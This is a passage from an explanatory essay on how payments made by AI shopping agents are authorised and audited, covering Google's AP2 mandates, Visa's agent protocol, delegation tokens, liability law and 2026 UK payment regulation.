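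The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, a stand-in for her card details that is valid for this purchase. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches its offer, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that offer. Each then signs a receipt.

This is an approval step, but its record is much better than the loan officer's one-line log because the signature covers a particular item and price. According to AP2, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw, but that depends on the trusted surface. In the rabbit example, the confirmation screen's text is separate from the mandates, so an auditor would also have to check that the two matched.

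### Trainers, bought in the customer's absence

In another example in AP2's documentation, a customer wants a particular pair of gold trainers in a women's size 9. Her open mandates let the agent buy one pair from one merchant for up to $200, and they expire after an hour. Thirteen seconds after the open mandates take effect, the agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199, and six seconds later it signs the closed checkout mandate.

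The wallet compares the amount and the payee with the open payment mandate, and the merchant compares the basket with the open checkout mandate. If either finds a condition that its software doesn't recognise, it must treat the condition as unmet. It can then request the customer's direct approval, which turns the purchase into the first kind.

The agent could not have bought anything without the customer's signature, but she would have given the same signature if the price had turned out to be $120. The agent made the decisions within the limits she set, though it had very little to decide because she had named the shoes, the size and the shop.

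Another example in the documentation is a customer who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Version 0.2 defines only two conditions on what an agent may buy, a list of merchants and a list of acceptable items. Neither can express "close to the main stage" unless someone lists the seats. Developers can define new conditions, but each merchant would need software that can process them. The agent could also omit the list of items and rely on the $1,000 limit, but then tickets at the back of the hall would also be valid.

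### What each side could prove

Suppose both customers complain. The table shows what the signed records would establish.

| | Rabbit | Trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | What the merchant offered and at what price | Any breach of the limits |
| Merchant | Approval of this exact basket | A purchase within the signed limits |
| Bank that issued the card | Approval of the amount, payee and card | A payment within the signed limits |

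If the merchant sends a different breed of rabbit, its signed offer shows what it promised, but not what it sent. If the customer denies approving the purchase, the merchant can produce her mandate. She would then need evidence that someone else had used her device or that the screen had shown something different from the mandate.

A $219 charge for the trainers would be easy to dispute because it exceeds the signed limit. A correct charge for the wrong item would be harder to dispute. If the customer asked for a size 8, the agent wrote "9" in the mandate, and she approved it without noticing, the merchant and the bank would still have passed every check. The conversation would show the agent's mistake, but the mandate has no standard field for the customer's own words, and the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what she wants.

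The agent's provider may have kept the conversation, but it is also the company she is complaining about. AP2 names the agent and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate. For the payment mandate, it names the agent, the wallet, the card network and the payment processor. The customer is on neither list, and the specification sets no period for keeping the records. Like the subpostmasters, she could depend on evidence held by the other side. Her bank might also struggle to get the evidence, because the current version of AP2 has no automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate that goes with a payment.

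A valid record of one purchase also may not show that the agent made another. Suppose the open mandates had allowed two shops, and a faulty agent used them at both. Each shop would see a valid purchase for $199, but the customer would pay $398 in total. The protocol forbids the agent to do this. Wallets and card networks may reject the second payment, but they don't have to. If a customer allows repeated purchases under an overall budget, someone also has to keep a running total.

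Still, these records have an advantage over those of Cigna or the Post Office. Companies with different interests hold copies, and some of those companies check the limits before any money moves.

### Visa's scheme, and adoption so far

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online guide with no named author, Visa's scheme focuses on proving which agent is contacting a merchant's server, using signed web requests. Google's protocol is meant to show what the customer authorised. In the trainers example, Visa's signature would help the merchant tell a known shopping agent from a bot imitating one, but it would not by itself show that the customer had set a $200 limit.

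The two schemes could complement each other, because AP2 leaves other systems to establish which agents a merchant should trust, and a recognised agent can still buy the wrong thing.

PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch of Google's protocol, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. By August 2026, the mandates were an optional part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a broader standard for shopping through agents. They apply only if both the merchant and the shopping platform support them.

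Support does not show how many people have bought anything this way. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that shoppers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, and that people still made the purchases. The sample programs in AP2's documentation use simulated payment companies. Banks and courts may therefore have little experience of using mandates to settle real disputes.

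### Tying an agent to a person

Whether an agent is shopping, reading a calendar, filing a form or negotiating with another company's software, the other side needs to know whom it represents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general method that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the widely used systems that let people sign in through another company or give an app access to their calendar without sharing a password.

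Their design uses three *tokens*, small data files that a service can verify:

- A *user ID token* identifies the person and comes from a sign-in provider such as Google.
- An *agent ID token* identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- A *delegation token* authorises that agent to act for that person. It refers to the other two, states what the agent may do and when the permission ends, and bears the person's signature.

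A description of an agent's limits can matter as much as its name. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent to help with a diagnosis. The patient's file includes a video assessment that the agent can't process, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat that it did not use all the information. If the agent's credentials had stated this limit, the hospital's software could have prompted a person to watch the video.

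The method creates a privacy risk because the sign-in provider takes part whenever the agent proves its identity, so it could track which services the agent visits. South and colleagues suggest credentials that the agent can present without going through a central provider, but these would need more work to deploy widely.

The authorisation must also be precise enough for software to enforce, and everyday phrases such as "private emails" are ambiguous. South and colleagues therefore prefer to limit the resources an agent can reach, such as files, accounts and websites. A user might write that the agent may edit one project's folders but must not open financial folders. A language model turns this into exact rules, which the user checks before they take effect.

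That check is another approval step, with familiar weaknesses. The user may miss a small error in a long list of rules. The list could be shorter if the agent asked for permission each time it did something unusual, but frequent requests cause what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue", and people start to agree without reading. South and colleagues suggest using fixed rules for routine actions and asking the user only about rare or sensitive ones.

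### When one agent instructs another

In an example by South and colleagues, a project-management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data. Alice passes on the user's request and its limits in ordinary language. Bob turns the limits into an exact rule, such as read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in one set of transactions. The rule is logged, and either the user or Alice approves it.

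It matters a great deal whether the customer or Alice approves Bob's interpretation of an instruction. Suppose the customer tells Alice to spend no more than $1,000 in total on two concert tickets, and Bob interprets this as $1,000 each. The customer would probably notice the mistake, but Alice might approve it. The log would then show an unbroken chain from the customer to a $2,000 purchase that the customer had ruled out and had no chance to stop.

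Cryptography can prevent part of this. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes credentials that an agent can narrow before passing them on but can't widen. If Alice's credential has a total limit of $1,000, Bob can't spend $2,000, however he reads the instruction. But he could still spend the whole $1,000 on seats behind a pillar. According to the survey, a language model may choose how much authority to pass on, so the agent may get more authority than the task needs.

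Withdrawing permission is also complicated when an agent works for several people. In one system the survey covers, a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent authorisation remains valid. If a couple have both authorised the agent and one of them withdraws, it can continue to act for the other. An auditor would then need to know whose authorisation covered each purchase.

Version 0.2 of Google's AP2 protocol does not specify how one shopping agent would pass a mandate to another. It describes this as possible in principle but outside its scope.

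### A valid purchase that nobody wanted

Breeden suggests that someone might soon ask an agent, for example, to "refresh my wardrobe". Suppose a customer signs a mandate for this that names four shops, sets a limit of £300 and lasts until the end of the month. Every signature is valid and the agent stays within the limits, but it buys three nearly identical grey jumpers in a sale with no returns.

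The signature proves that someone used a key to approve the mandate, but not that the customer realised how much the mandate allowed. She probably understood the £300 limit but may not have thought about duplicates or returns. The gap between consent and understanding is wider here than in the rabbit example, where she could see what she was getting.

| Question | Rabbit, confirmed on the spot | Trainers, bought under a standing instruction |
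|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Whoever unlocked the customer's device or app | The same for the limits; the agent for the purchase |
| What did they see? | The basket, if the screen was accurate | The limits, not the final basket |
| What could they do? | Decline this purchase | Refuse or narrow the limits; later control depends on the agent's app |
| Did they examine the case? | Not recorded | Not recorded |
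| Did it make a difference? | Declining would have stopped it | The limits ruled out other purchases, but the agent chose within them |
| Is the record unaltered? | Signatures and hashes expose changes | Signatures and hashes expose changes |
| Is it complete? | The conversation and rejected options are missing | So are the agent's search and any other use of the mandate |

The customer could rule out some bad purchases by adding conditions, such as forbidding items that can't be returned and allowing only one jumper. But she can't foresee every mistake, and a mandate with 30 conditions would be harder to check than one with three. Asking her to confirm each item instead would bring back prompt fatigue.

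It might help more if, before she signed, the trusted surface showed her the worst purchase the mandate would allow, such as a single £300 coat that she couldn't return. If she still signed, her signature would be much better evidence that she understood the risk. The agent's provider could also keep her original request with the mandate, so an investigator could compare them.

Easy returns would reduce the need for either. If the customer could reverse a purchase within two weeks for free, it would be less binding, and she would see the actual jumpers before deciding whether to keep them. Returns don't work for a concert that has already taken place or for money sent to a fraudster.

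### Who pays for the agent's mistake

AP2 is meant to give card networks evidence to help them assign responsibility, but it does not determine who pays. In the wardrobe example, the evidence mainly protects the merchant and the bank. The customer's signature could make her the moral crumple zone, the person blamed for the failures of an agent whose provider chose the model, wrote the software that drafted the mandate and perhaps signed it for her.

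In the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, the doctrine of *apparent authority* means a person can be bound by what their agent does if an outsider could reasonably believe the agent had permission. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how this will apply to AI. A signed mandate would reduce the need to judge by appearances, because the merchant could check the actual limits. That would help the merchant if the purchase was within those limits and the customer if it wasn't.

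South and colleagues also point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted. The act can release someone from a mistake they made while dealing with an automated system, if the system gave them no reasonable way to correct it. This might help a customer who mistyped a quantity in a shop's system, but it is less clear that it would help someone whose own agent misread her request.

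Critics of per-decision records would probably want the agent's provider to pay for such mistakes. That would give the provider a good reason to improve the agent, and nobody would have to judge how carefully the customer read the screen. But someone would still need a record of her original request to establish that the jumpers weren't what she had asked for. Otherwise, customers could make the provider pay for anything they came to regret.

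### Breeden's speech and the British consultation

In her speech on 30 June 2026, Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", and that regulators had not designed their frameworks with autonomous agents in mind. She said that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be needed, but she did not propose a replacement or rule out human approval for some actions. In the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers described her remarks as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough.

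Breeden asked how users can securely consent to payments, especially when a single instruction covers several transactions. She also asked how to settle disputes and assign liability for mistaken or fraudulent purchases, and how authorities could stop AI firms and payment companies from building separate systems that don't work together.

Two weeks later, Britain's HM Treasury opened its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). According to the law firm Linklaters, the consultation covers how the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments should adapt to agents. The payment for the jumpers may not count as unauthorised, because the customer authorised the agent to spend the money. The consultation closed on 6 October 2026.

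The government has already decided to remove the current legal requirements for *strong customer authentication*, the extra check, such as a code or fingerprint, often required when people pay online. Mondaq's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026) says the FCA will replace them with rules that focus more on outcomes. A central part of these checks is linking the customer's approval to a specific amount and payee. That is simple in the rabbit example, but harder for the trainers, because the customer approved a maximum of $200 before the agent settled on a price of $199.

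The FCA expects agents to take on more of this work, and its *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* describes a future in which AI initiates transactions and carries out decisions within agreed limits. GoCardless, a payments company with an interest in the market, reports in *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) that the review found current payment rules assume a person approves each transaction. GoCardless also says the government has promised a "trust framework" covering legal liability and the identity of agents.

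*To Modernity And Beyond!* (Mondaq, 2026) says the Treasury hoped to respond to the consultation by the end of 2026 and to have the new regime in force by the end of 2028, but that both dates might slip.
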